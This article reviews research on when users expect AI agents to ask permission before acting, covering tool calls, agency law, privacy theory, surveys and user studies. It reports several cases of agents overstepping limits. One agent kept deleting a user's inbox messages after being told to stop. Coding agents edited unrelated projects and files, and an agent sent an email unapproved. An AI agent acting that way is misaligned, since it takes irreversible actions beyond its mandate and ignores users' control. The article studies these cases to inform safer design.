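# Which Actions Users Expect AI Agents to Ask About First

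## What does it mean for an AI agent to need permission?

An AI agent is a system built on a language model (the kind of software behind ChatGPT and Claude) that takes actions for a user, such as sending email, changing files or making payments, rather than only answering questions. When users give an agent a task, they usually describe the result they want and leave out most of the steps. They are happy for the agent to take some of those steps without telling them, but expect it to send a permission request before taking others. A permission request is a message in which the agent pauses and asks the user to allow or refuse a specific action.

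Under-escalation is an error in which an agent takes a consequential or hard-to-reverse action without asking when the user expected to be asked. Over-escalation is the opposite error, in which the agent asks when the user expected it to proceed. Researchers have used surveys, interviews and experiments to find out which actions users expect agents to ask about. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2025 and 2026, and much of it comes from small or scripted studies.

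### Tool calls and the moment before an action

A language model produces text, which alone cannot charge a card or delete a file. To let the model act, a developer gives it tools, which are named operations with defined inputs, such as searching for hotels or sending an email. When the model "calls" a tool, it outputs a structured request with the tool's name and inputs, and other software carries out the request. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, states that the model "never runs anything on its own".

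The application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools. The model replies with one or more tool calls, the application runs them and returns the results, and this repeats until the model finishes. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) calls the part that proposes actions the planner and the part that runs them the executor.

A permission request comes after an agent chooses an action and before the action is carried out. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of a tool that cancels customer orders and that its developer has marked as needing approval. When the model calls the tool for order 123, the software records an interruption, saves the state of the run and returns control to the application without cancelling the order. Once someone approves or rejects the call, even much later, the same run resumes from the saved state.

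A permission check works only where the application controls the execution. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the application usually learns of those calls after they have finished. The check also has to be built into the software. If a user only writes "confirm before acting" in the instructions, the safeguard depends entirely on the model following that instruction. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who gave an open-source agent that instruction. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. The specification of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a tool call.

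### Booking a hotel

Suppose a user writes, "Book me a hotel in Lisbon for the design conference, under €150 a night." The agent can use a browser, the user's email and calendar, and a payment card. The inbox contains a confirmation for another hotel, which the user booked weeks ago for the same nights at €190.

| Step | Relation to the request | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Book a room under €150 | Stated | It is the task |
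| Search hotel sites | Implied | The agent cannot book without it |
| Read the conference dates in the calendar | Implied | The user gave no dates |
| Pay in advance | Implied | Every suitable room requires prepayment |
| Email the hotel about a late arrival | Left open | Helpful, but the booking stands without it |
| Cancel the €190 booking | Left open | The user may want only one room, or may be keeping the old one in reserve |
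| Save the card on the hotel's website | Excluded by implication | It serves later purchases |
| Book a room at €165 | Excluded outright | It breaks the limit |

Small changes in the situation can move a step from one row to another. If the user had given the dates, the agent would have had no reason to open the calendar. If one decent hotel took payment at the desk, it would be unclear whether the agent had permission to pay in advance. The price limit is also ambiguous, since a €146 room with a €6 city tax is under €150 only if the limit excludes tax.

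Some of an agent's questions to the user ask for a missing fact rather than permission. If the calendar shows two design conferences, for example, the agent needs to know which one the user meant. An agent may also know every fact it needs and still lack permission. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of 156 test scenarios for agents, separates the two kinds of question by giving a model four possible responses: act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse.

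### Able, required, wanted, asked about

The agent's tools and passwords determine what it is technically able to do, which is much more than book a hotel. With access to the inbox, it could read ten years of email. But being able to take an action does very little to settle whether the agent needs permission for it. In one of Pochampally's examples, a user tells an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. Moving a thumbnail to the trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, is a reasonable way to follow the instruction. Deleting it permanently is different because the user can't get it back, even though the instruction is the same and the agent can do both.

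An action is required only if the agent cannot complete the assigned task without it. Overreach is any action or data access that goes beyond what the task called for, whether or not the user would welcome it. Yan gives the example of an agent that reads the user's bank activity to help with a trip budget, which might well be useful but is not something the user asked for.

Whether the user would want the action is therefore a separate question. Cancelling the €190 booking could be exactly what the user wanted. Pochampally had three computer-science students label the scenarios, including 12 pairs that differed only in whether the user had requested the action or something narrower. The share of votes for going ahead fell from 80.6% to 52.8% when the action was unrequested, but the majority still favoured acting in 8 of the 12 unrequested cases. Three students are weak evidence about users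 in general, but their votes show that people can regard a step as outside the request and still not object to it.

That leaves what the user expects to be asked about, which can include the payment. Every room under the limit requires prepayment, so the agent must pay, and a user who wants the room wants it paid for. The same user may still want to see the hotel's name, the total and the cancellation terms first, because they agreed to pay for a room, but not specifically to pay €146 a night for a non-refundable one at this hotel. Yan draws the same distinction between task authorisation and personal preference, using a ride to the airport as the example. The agent has to spend money to book the ride the user asked for, but the user may prefer to be asked first.

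Conversely, a user who left out the dates may find it tiresome to be asked whether the agent can look them up in their calendar, even though a calendar is private. The agent can't tell from its list of tools or the wording of the task which of these reactions a given user will have.

### Two older accounts of unstated limits

The law of agency, which deals with one person acting on behalf of another (the "principal"), addresses what incomplete instructions cover. Under the *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), part of the American Law Institute's influential summary of American common law, an agent acts with actual authority if he or she reasonably believes, based on what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants the agent to act that way.

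Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025), a teaching text, divides actual authority into express and implied. Express authority covers what the principal directed, and implied authority covers whatever a reasonable person would consider "necessary or incidental" to it. Someone whose job is to drive a package across the country may buy petrol on the principal's behalf, but has no authority to sell a house. In a subtler example, an agent has authority to sign a contract for some first-edition books, but loses it when the seller slips in a clause that sends the buyer's unrelated injury claims to arbitration. A court reached the same result in a real case, in which a tax and estate-planning attorney had signed an arbitration agreement inside a hospital admission form. Saving a card at checkout is somewhat similar, because it is bundled with an act the user authorised but concerns something else.

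*AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) applies implied authority to software, using an example similar to the hotel booking. A principal allows up to $100 to get a document delivered by 10 a.m. A private carrier charges $95 and the postal service $75. Given recent trouble with the mail, an agent who picks the carrier is probably acting within its authority. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded that authority and may owe the principal the extra $50. By the same reasoning, the hotel agent could choose a €140 room near the venue over a €95 room an hour away.

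The Restatement also requires an agent to follow the principal's meaning of an instruction when the agent knows that meaning. Otherwise, a reasonable person's reading applies. So an assistant who knows that an employer always includes tax in a price limit cannot justify exceeding the limit after tax by saying that most people leave tax out.

Agency law applies to AI agents only by analogy. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes a Restatement comment that computer programs are at present "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" and cannot be agents at common law. The practical difference is larger than this doctrinal one, because human agents can face financial and even criminal penalties for exceeding their authority, as Riedl and Desai point out, and software agents cannot. Requiring an AI agent to ask permission before a payment therefore has to provide some of the restraint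 that the threat of liability provides with people. Authority also concerns whether an agent may act at all, and a principal can grant it and still want to be consulted before the agent acts.

For steps that move personal information, a theory of privacy is more helpful. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) ties the protection of privacy to the norms of particular settings, so a flow of information that is proper in one setting can be improper in another. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes five parts of those norms: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type it is, and the condition on which it passes. For example, a landlord expects prospective tenants to give details of their finances, but it would be improper for a colleague to ask for the same details.

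In the hotel case, suppose the calendar shows a hospital appointment on the day of travel. The agent can properly use that entry to work out that the user will arrive late. But if it then emails the hotel and gives the appointment as the reason, it has told the hotel something the hotel has no claim to know, even though it has spent nothing, deleted nothing and kept to the price limit.

On this theory, consent is only one of the conditions that can apply to a flow. Some flows need no special approval because the setting already permits them. A hotel, for example, must have its guest's name. Nissenbaum also argues that notice and a chance to refuse are not enough to make a practice respect privacy. Asking permission therefore does not solve every privacy problem, since a hurried tap on "allow" does not make it appropriate to disclose a hospital visit.

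Tsai and Bagdasarian extend this idea from information to actions in general. For example, whether an agent should delete an email depends on what the email contains, whether the user wanted to erase sensitive messages or clear out junk, and whether the account is for work or personal use. They argue that rules that ignore such context are too permissive in some situations and too restrictive in others.

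### Three ways of deciding

At each tool call, some part of the system has to determine whether the action runs, stops or goes to the user. Yan describes three designs for this and compares them in an experiment.

The simplest form of permission is a request before each action. The agent waits for the user to approve the hotel search, then the look at the calendar, then the payment, and so on. This leaves every decision to the user, but Yan notes the danger that users will approve requests without much thought.

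In automated review, a second model checks each action before it runs. Based on the task and the proposed step, it either lets the step run or sends it to the user. It would probably allow the hotel search and hold the payment. The user gets fewer interruptions, but somebody else's model determines which actions need permission, and that boundary may be hard to inspect.

A standing rule is a setting the user chooses in advance that allows all actions of a given kind, refuses them, or requires the agent to ask first. Yan's version covers four kinds of action (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information) and has three settings ("allow", "ask" and "never"). Standing rules have a loose legal precedent. Under the Restatement, a principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise breach an agent's duty of loyalty, and that consent can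 cover either one specific act or acts of a specified type, provided the agent has disclosed the material facts.

Standing rules are difficult to design because they apply to whole kinds of action. Choosing "allow" for private information would let the agent read the user's old letters as well as the conference dates. Cancelling the €190 booking fits none of the four headings neatly, so the designer must also choose what happens to actions that no rule covers. Yan's working prototype refers them to the user, but the simplified version used in the experiment ran them automatically. A standing rule also settles a matter beforehand only if the user picks "allow" or "never". Under "ask", the user must still approve each action of that kind as it comes up. Commercial products mix the designs. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, for example, rules, a reviewing model and the user can each decide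 whether a tool call goes ahead.

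## Which actions do people say an agent must check first?

People are clearest about wanting an agent to check with them when a lot is at stake. The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that gathers public opinion on AI, surveyed about a thousand people on AI agents. Its *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that around eight in ten preferred systems that ask permission before acting in high-stakes settings, even if that makes them slower. Its examples of high stakes were handling money, suggesting medical actions and organising family logistics.

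The participants came from around 70 countries, and the Collective Intelligence Project describes the sample as stratified and representative. The survey is part of the project's *Global Dialogues* series, which uses Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies, so people who rarely go online are probably missing. The published summary doesn't include the exact wording of the question or separate results for money, medicine and family matters.

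*People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a November 2025 forum in which 503 people in the United States and India received balanced briefing material, questioned experts and discussed agents in small groups. The participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial ones. They became more open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent finalises an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* gives the same account, and neither summary includes percentages. Meta, PayPal, Microsoft and other companies with an interest in agents were partners in the forum.

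"High stakes" covers many different actions, though. The most detailed evidence on particular actions comes from software developers, whose coding agents already send them permission requests during the workday.

### Reading, changing and deleting files

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and used the interviews to build a survey. They kept responses from 115 people. The 107 who had noticed agents asking for permission, or weren't sure whether they had, went on to questions about which requests they would grant. The team recruited survey respondents through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, and over half worked in Sweden or Brazil. The sample doesn't represent developers in general, and it is even less representative of people who use an agent to book a hotel.

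The shares below are of those 107 people. Root access means full control of a computer, including the parts that ordinary programs cannot touch.

| Request | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to grant | 98.1% |
| Access in a controlled or isolated environment | More likely to grant | 82.2% |
| Access with clear bounds | More likely to grant | 81.3% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to grant | 69.2% |
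| An action that does not match the task | Less likely to grant | 67.3% |
| Access to sensitive data | Would never grant | 61.7% |
| Access to email or other personal information | Would never grant | 58.9% |
| Root access | Would never grant | 56.1% |
| Deletion | Would never grant | 23.4% |

Nearly all respondents were more willing to grant read-only access, which lets an agent look at files without changing them, than other requests, but they may still want the agent to ask before it reads. Most of the same respondents would never let an agent see sensitive data. Three interviewees wanted the agent to stay within a particular file, folder or working directory.

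There is less evidence about changing files. Salerno and colleagues report that 76.6% check requests more carefully when the agent asks to write, delete or gain higher privileges, but they give no separate figure for ordinary edits. Three interviewees said they were less comfortable with requests to write.

A coding agent has to edit files to be of much use, but two interviewees described edits they hadn't intended. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change a single project, and the agent changed other projects too. The other sometimes gave an agent full permission and found that it had created extra files and altered the README, the file that introduces a project to its readers. Both cases are overreach as the previous section uses the term, even though the agents stayed within the access they had.

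Deletion makes developers more cautious. Most respondents were reluctant to allow it, but only 23.4% refused on principle. One interviewee, whose agent had once asked to delete the C drive (the main disk of a Windows computer), responds to deletion requests by asking why. Even if the reason is good, this person would rather do the deleting, and keeps backups in case something goes wrong. Another interviewee rejects deletion requests. Deletion seems well suited to a permission request, because for most of these developers the answer depends on the case, and an agent can't work it out just from knowing that the action is a deletion.

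A poor fit with the task put off almost as many people (67.3%) as deletion did (69.2%). A designer who sorts actions only by type will therefore miss much of what developers consider when deciding.

### How much of a task people would hand over

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) looked at a much wider range of activities in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*. They surveyed 289 US adults who had used AI before. They wrote short descriptions of 45 tasks, five in each of nine areas of life, and showed each person one randomly chosen task from each area, which produced 2,601 judgements.

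People rated how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if the system could do the whole task, from 0 ("none") to 4 ("the entire amount"). This measures how much work people want to hand over, but not when the agent should stop and ask.

| Area | Average score | Tasks included |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | Booking trips, tracing lost bags, packing lists |
| Communication | 2.37 | Drafting messages, translating, making appointments |
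| Learning | 2.26 | Practising a language, making flashcards, coding |
| Household | 2.09 | Finding recipes, adjusting heating and lighting |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | Budgeting, managing subscriptions, tracking credit |
| Work | 1.96 | Expense claims, job applications, hiring |
| Physical health | 1.95 | Interpreting symptoms, managing medication |
| Creative work | 1.93 | Writing, editing video, designing games |
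| Mental health | 1.51 | Journaling, coping strategies |

In most cases, people wanted AI to do part of the task. They wanted it to do the entire task in 15.0% of cases and none of it in 16.0%. The share of "none" answers was highest for mental health, at 31.8%. People were more divided on personal finance than its middling average suggests. It had the second-highest share of "none" (18.7%) and the third-highest share of "the entire amount" (17.0%).

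The team then estimated how each of several factors related to these answers, holding the others constant. Trust in the agent had the strongest link. People wanted 0.47 of a point more automation for each extra point of trust on a five-point scale. A two-point difference in trust therefore corresponded to slightly more than the gap in desired automation between travel and mental health. People who had already used AI for the same task wanted 0.16 of a point more. Those who expected to save money also wanted somewhat more, and those who worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling wanted somewhat less.

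Respondents who wanted the AI to take a leading role in a human-AI team also wanted more automation (0.20 per point), but the two preferences are so similar that this link explains little. Respondents rated trust and automation for the same task within a few minutes of each other, so the link between the two does not show that making an agent more trusted would lead people to delegate more. About 88% of respondents called themselves at least moderately knowledgeable about AI, and 62% had a positive view of it.

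### Sending messages

Communication scored almost as high as travel, and 25.3% of answers there gave the AI the entire task, more than in any other area. Three of the five communication tasks were drafting messages, translating and summarising conversations, which an agent can do without contacting anybody. These answers therefore don't necessarily mean that people want agents to send messages unchecked, since someone who wants an AI to draft a whole email may well want to read it before it goes out.

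The other two tasks, scheduling appointments and dealing with customer service, do involve contact with other people. Wheeler and colleagues asked respondents to describe in their own words how the AI should do a task, and in 76.8% of the answers about appointments, respondents asked it to do the job itself. But one respondent who wanted the agent to find and coordinate times added that it should "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". That would let the agent write to the clinic about free slots without asking the user first.

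The 58.9% that Salerno and colleagues report is for access to email. They give no figure for sending messages, which differs from reading an inbox. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of 20 students who used an AI agent, participants wanted control when an action was both irreversible and visible to others, which describes sending an email well.

### Paying

Far more surveys cover payments, most of them by companies that sell products or services related to shopping or payment. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,026 US adults by SEON, a fraud-prevention company. Half said they were uncomfortable with an agent using their credit card details to complete a purchase they had requested.

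These people were uneasy about a required action, like the prepayment in the hotel booking. It is unknown how many of the uncomfortable half would be satisfied if the agent asked for permission. Some may not want an agent to hold their card details at all.

Many people seem willing to let an agent choose a product but want to place the order themselves. In a survey by the consulting firm Accenture, 32% of consumers would let an agent make the final purchasing decision, within limits such as price, and then make the payment themselves, the trade magazine Chain Store Age reports. Only 9% would let it shop autonomously and complete the purchase as well. The survey covered 25,590 people in 16 countries, according to Blockport's *74% Trust AI to Shop, 9% Allow Fully Autonomous Purchases*.

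Wheeler and colleagues add little about payments, although one of their areas is personal finance. The tasks in that area were analysing financial reports, combining account information, budgeting, and managing subscriptions and credit. Travel booking is the clearest example of a purchase among the 45 tasks, but its average also covers packing lists and restaurant tips.

### Personal data, system settings and accounts

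Respondents to Salerno and colleagues' survey were firmest in refusing agents sensitive data, personal information and root access. Interviewees also ruled out passwords, access tokens, confidential company data and personal files. One interviewee decides whether the data is safe to share before giving an agent a task, and does not use an agent if it isn't.

Refusing access is different from wanting to be asked about it. A developer who would never let an agent into their email doesn't need a permission request, and a standing rule that blocks access would suit them better. But these respondents were thinking about coding agents, which rarely have a reason to open anyone's email. Someone who asks an agent to sort their inbox has already decided to let it read their messages. The 58.9% figure is therefore a poor guide to what users of a general-purpose assistant would refuse.

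Some interviewees worried more about the company behind the agent than about the agent's next step. One considered where their code was sent and whether someone might use it to train a model. Another felt more comfortable when the employer ran the model on its own systems. An agent that asked before reading each file would not help either of them much, because they are concerned about what happens to the data afterward.

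Wheeler and colleagues found that concern about privacy was highest for mental health and personal finance, at 3.32 on a five-point scale, and lowest for learning, at 2.34. But with the other factors held constant, they found no detectable link between privacy concern and how much automation people wanted. Privacy may still matter to people, because the model adjusts for differences between the nine areas, so the result cannot reflect their greater worry about finance than about learning. Someone who distrusts an agent with their data may also have already given it a low score for trust.

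There is hardly any direct evidence about changes to accounts, such as a new password, a different recovery address or a closed profile. The nearest figure is the 56.1% of practitioners who would never grant root access. In the interviews, one practitioner would be "very, very extremely careful" about an agent installing drivers or changing system settings, and would probably make the change by hand. Another did not want an agent to update any settings. Both were talking about their work computers, where a bad setting can lose them a day. Their answers don't show whether shoppers feel the same about an agent correcting the delivery address on a store account.

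None of Wheeler and colleagues' 45 tasks involves changing a password or a security setting. The closest is managing subscriptions, which includes cancelling them. One respondent wanted an agent to cancel a service and then show proof that it had done so, which is not a request to be consulted first. Blockport lists subscription renewals among the tasks that people in the Accenture survey were most willing to hand over. But renewing a subscription is easier to reverse than losing access to an account, so these findings may not apply to changes to passwords or security settings.

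### How the question changes the answer

Two polls about purchases appear to contradict each other. In a Visa survey reported by Chain Store Age, six in ten consumers would not let AI spend any amount without approval. In a survey by the marketing agency Croud, reported by ConsumerAffairs (2026), 69% of Americans would let AI buy something for them without asking them to approve each purchase.

The words "individual transaction" may explain part of the difference. Someone who tells an agent to reorder washing powder whenever it costs less than $15 has approved the purchases in advance, but will not approve each one. They could truthfully say yes to Croud and also tell Visa that AI may spend nothing without approval. Croud also counted people as willing if they accepted just one such purchase, and people had the most trust in AI buying routine products. Differences between the two samples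 may also contribute.

Two surveys by Radial, a logistics company, show how much results depend on the answers people can choose from. According to Chain Store Age, 53% of consumers would require approval before any purchase, but just 34% would let an assistant act only if they approved each action. Another 23% wanted suggestions only, and 21% did not want AI acting for them at all. These last three answers seem to be alternatives in a single question. If so, all three groups rejected unapproved purchases, and together they make up 78%, more than twice the share who chose approval.

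Naming a company in the question can change the result even more. In a May 2026 Harris Poll survey for Visa, 23% of US consumers trusted generative AI to handle payments for them. According to Visa, the figure was 61% when the question said Visa would secure the transaction. Visa presents this as evidence of its brand's value. It also shows that the limits people state on AI payments can depend on who they imagine will fix any problems.

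The studies differ most on how many people appear to want an AI to ask first. In the Collective Intelligence Project's survey, eight in ten people preferred systems that seek permission. Wheeler and colleagues asked an open question about how the AI should perform a task, and one member of the team sorted 2,156 usable answers. Only 8.8% of them, or about 190, explicitly kept review, approval, a choice, an override or the final decision for the user.

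The two figures measure different things. The Collective Intelligence Project counted people, and it gave them permission-seeking as an option in settings it had already described as high-stakes. Wheeler and colleagues counted answers, up to nine from each person, to a question that did not mention approval, so respondents had to think of it themselves and make the effort to type it. Many of the tasks, such as a packing list or a set of flashcards, also gave them nothing to approve.

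The open question was also not shown to anyone who wanted the AI to do none of a task, which left out the people most protective of their own role. Of the answers given, 66.2% asked the AI to help, suggest, explain or work alongside the user. Someone who writes "help me compare flights" probably expects to choose the flight, but that answer would count as keeping the final decision only if it said so. The 8.8% is best taken as the share of answers that mentioned control unprompted, and the share of people who expect some control is likely to be a good deal higher.

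The eight-in-ten figure may overstate how many people would prefer an agent that asks first in daily use. Survey respondents give up nothing by choosing the more careful of two systems when the examples are money and medicine. The question mentioned slower performance, but respondents had not experienced an agent's twentieth request of the afternoon. The figure also doesn't show how many of its steps an agent should ask about.

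Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people prefer "bounded autonomy", in which an agent does much of the work and the user keeps authority over the important decisions. Some answers fit that description exactly. One respondent, for example, wanted the AI to act autonomously but submit major changes for approval. But fewer than one answer in ten explicitly asked for control, so the conclusion relies heavily on what the requests for help and collaboration imply.

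Many respondents were also judging something they had never tried. The Collective Intelligence Project found that almost nobody had yet delegated financial matters to AI. In Radial's surveys, 58% were open to ordering through an AI assistant, while 6% had done it. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans an open-ended question about AI, fewer than 1% mentioned agents.

A better question would name a specific action and let people choose among the responses an agent can give. Before the experiment described in the previous section, Yan asked participants whether an assistant should go ahead with steps such as buying an unrequested add-on or permanently deleting an old record. Participants could answer "Ask me first" rather than having to allow or refuse the step.

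## What makes people want to approve an action?

Sending an email is consequential, hard to take back and visible to someone else. The email also goes out under the user's name and may reveal private information. People want to approve emails, but that alone doesn't show which of these properties they care about. This matters for actions that no survey has covered. If people mainly care about permanence, an agent should ask before erasing a private note but can post a comment without asking if the user can delete it later. If they mainly care about what others see, it should do the reverse.

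### Five tasks with one agent

The most direct evidence comes from *Assistant or Actor?*, in which Pochampally, An and Chen of Virginia Tech had 20 undergraduate computer science students do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can read and write files, browse the web and send messages. All the students had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw or anything comparable. The researchers gave the agent folders of invented documents and a test email account.

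The researchers labelled each task in advance for privacy, stakes and reversibility. After each task, the students rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven measures, including how well it had done, how much they trusted it and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

| Task | Privacy | Stakes | Reversible | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | Low | Yes | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
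| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | Moderate | No | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Low | Moderate | Yes | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | Low | Yes | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | Moderate | High | No | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The students wanted to be asked first significantly more for the email than for any other task. They also trusted the agent least with the email, and significantly less than with every task except the schedule. But they did not report a significantly greater need to supervise the agent or verify its work.

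The submission check had the highest stakes, because a mistake could mean handing in the wrong version of a final assignment, but people cared least about being asked before it. The researchers conclude that stakes alone do not explain the reaction to the email, and that the email being both irreversible and visible to other people probably does.

### Regret without a mistake

The students also wrote down the most confusing or risky part of each task. For the email, all 20 objected that OpenClaw had sent it without checking with them first. One thought this was risky but added that the agent "did a good job with the information provided". Another wanted a safeguard "even though I prompted OpenClaw to send the email once written".

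The researchers call this reaction delegation regret, meaning regret that an agent acted without authorisation even though it did the task well. They distinguish it from two older problems with automation, the loss of trust after a system makes a mistake and "automation surprise". Researchers first described automation surprise in pilots who could not tell why the cockpit automation had done something, even when the action was correct. The students knew what OpenClaw had done, and most thought the email was adequate or good. They objected because OpenClaw had sent it before they could approve it.

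Here, "without authorisation" means that the students had not approved that particular message, just as the user in the hotel example had not approved that particular room. The agent did not overreach, since its task was to draft and send an email.

It is also unclear how satisfied the students were. The email had the lowest success rating of the five tasks, at 3.70. The student who told OpenClaw to send it explained that they might have wanted to include or leave out some context, which is a worry about content as well as authority. The question also invited complaints, although it is striking that all 20 students made the same one. A stricter test would check whether students who would not have changed the email still objected.

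### Was it the irreversibility?

The researchers labelled both the email and the submission check as irreversible and moderately private. Only the stakes label differed, and it was higher for the submission check. Irreversibility as they labelled it therefore cannot explain why the wish to be asked was 2.25 points stronger for the email.

The labels, though, describe the whole task rather than the agent's part in it. Handing in the wrong assignment may be irreversible, but OpenClaw only identified a file, and the student could check it before submitting. With the email, the agent took the final step itself. The submission check is therefore a poor test of whether stakes matter. A better test would have the agent upload the assignment, and students would probably then want to be asked first.

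The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways, including the type of action and its social consequences. They claim only that high stakes alone are not enough to produce the reaction to the email. This claim applies only to the stakes of a task, since no student saw the agent take a high-stakes action.

The ratings fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that students want to approve what an agent does to the outside world in their name. In four of the five tasks, the agent mainly gave the student information or advice, so it had little to ask about. In the fifth, it sent an email on the student's behalf. The email and the internship comparison both had moderate stakes, but students could ignore an internship recommendation they disliked.

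The order of the tasks may also have contributed. Every student did the email task second, so it was the first time they saw the agent do something consequential, and they may have been more used to the agent by the later tasks. They were also reacting to a version of OpenClaw that sends emails without showing the user a draft first. People who know they will see a draft might respond differently.

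### An experiment that would separate the explanations

*Assistant or Actor?* calls for a factorial experiment, in which researchers test every combination of the properties while keeping the action itself the same. Suppose an agent writes a short biography and saves it to a student's profile on a university website. The versions differ in whether only the student or everyone at the university can see the profile, and in whether the student can edit the text later or the site locks it for the year. The table shows how strongly participants would want to be asked first if each of three explanations were correct.

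| Version | Only permanence matters | Only visibility matters | Only the combination matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private, editable | Weakly | Weakly | Weakly |
| Private, locked | Strongly | Weakly | Weakly |
| Public, editable | Weakly | Strongly | Weakly |
| Public, locked | Strongly | Strongly | Strongly |

An email is public and can't be changed once sent, so all three explanations predict the same reaction to it. A private version that can't be changed and a public version that can would help distinguish the explanations, but none of the five student tasks resembles either. Permanence and visibility might also each increase people's desire to approve an action, in which case reactions to these two versions would fall between reactions to a private, editable version and a public, permanent one.

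Keeping the stakes equal would be difficult. An embarrassing sentence does more harm on a public profile than on a private one, and more harm if it stays there for a year. The researchers could ask participants how bad a mistake would be in each version and adjust for their answers. They could also vary the stakes directly, for example by having an employer use some of the profiles to choose interns, which would make eight versions. If they also varied whether the agent saves the text or only proposes it, there would be 16 versions, and the study would test the simpler explanation too.

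Few people would carefully judge 16 nearly identical situations, but each participant needs to see only some of them. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026), an experiment on whether using AI at work makes people less likely to ask colleagues for help, had 32 versions of its AI scenario and showed each participant eight. Randomizing the order would keep the email from always coming second. Participants in such a study only imagine the situation, so the most informative versions would be worth repeating with a working agent.

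### Degrees of reversibility

Even a perfect experiment would have to decide what counts as reversible. If a classmate reads the biography before the student corrects it, the correction does not make the classmate forget it. Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024), in *From Interaction to Impact*, ran workshops with 12 experts to classify the effects of actions in phone apps. The team began with three kinds of reversibility and ended with five:

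- The user can undo the action at once, in a single step.
- Undoing it takes several steps.
- The user can undo it only within a time limit, as with a messaging app that lets people retract a message for two minutes.
- It becomes harder to undo at later stages. A shopper can simply cancel an order before it ships, but has to return it afterwards.
- Undoing it requires outside help, such as customer service restoring a deleted account.

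The classification has ten categories, divided into 35 subcategories. One covers what remains after the user reverses an action, such as the edit history of a shared document. Another covers effects on other people, including changes in how they see the user. Others concern whether the user can tell that an action worked, and whether its effects are immediate or delayed. For example, someone who switches off a garden watering system by phone may not learn that the command failed until the water bill arrives.

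Zhang and colleagues then asked 15 people to record actions in common apps, looking for ones that users would be uncomfortable leaving to an agent. Sixteen annotators rated these by how much they would want to intervene. They would let the agent act automatically in 26.8% of the 209 usable recordings, and would want to confirm the action or see a summary first in 49.3%. They would want to do the remaining 23.9% themselves, so a permission request would not be enough for those actions. A typical example was permanently deleting an account.

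These shares don't measure how often people would want to be asked in ordinary phone use, because the participants deliberately looked for uncomfortable actions. When the same annotators rated samples from two existing collections of app tasks, most of them browsing and searching, they wanted to confirm or take over 7.8% of one and 1.9% of the other.

Two annotators initially rated each action. They agreed on how much they would want to intervene in 95.0% of cases, but on the kind of reversibility in only 55.5%. The figures are not strictly comparable, since there were more options for reversibility. But they suggest that a rule such as "ask before anything irreversible" is harder to apply than it sounds, because even trained people often disagree about what is reversible. The team did not test which of the ten categories best predicts the wish to intervene, but researchers could use the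 classification as a list of properties to vary in an experiment.

### What made people want a pause

In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked people for their reasons as they watched an agent work. The team, most of whom worked at Apple, recruited 20 co-workers for a Wizard-of-Oz study. Each participant typed requests into a chat window and watched a cursor move around a real website, not knowing that a researcher in another room was controlling it. Half booked a holiday rental and half shopped for electronics. The researcher did some tasks correctly, made deliberate mistakes in others, and also took steps that involved money or contact with a stranger.

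Participants consistently wanted to give explicit permission before anything irreversible. One did not want the agent to press the "buy" button for something that could not be cancelled. One participant also found it "a bit scary" when the agent was about to start a voice call with customer service, and would have expected it to ask whether it was a good time. The user can easily hang up, but by then another person is already on the line. This is some evidence that contact with other people matters even when an action isn't permanent.

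The amount of money also mattered. One participant thought people would soon let an agent pay for a pizza but might hesitate over larger purchases. This suggests that stakes matter, at least when the agent is spending money. Another participant was happy for the agent to log in and add a payment method but wanted it to stop just before the final click.

Some participants wanted the agent to pause even when little was at stake. One gave the example of registering a bus card for the first time. This was "not a high stakes situation", but the participant didn't know the website and would want the agent to go step by step in case something went wrong. But participants were comfortable leaving the work to the agent on pages they knew well.

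The bus card and pizza examples suggest that people consider how likely a mistake is as well as how much harm it would do. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models when an agent should best ask for confirmation, makes the similar point that people's willingness to confirm depends partly on how reliable they believe the agent is, which can differ from how reliable it actually is. On this view, people want to be asked when the expected harm from a mistake, including the trouble of fixing it, outweighs the inconvenience of being interrupted. Irreversibility matters because it makes mistakes hard to repair, and visibility because other people may remember them.

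This could explain much of the reaction to the email, which had the lowest ratings for both trust and success. Delegation regret implies that people would object even if they were sure the agent had made no mistake, but neither study settles whether they would.

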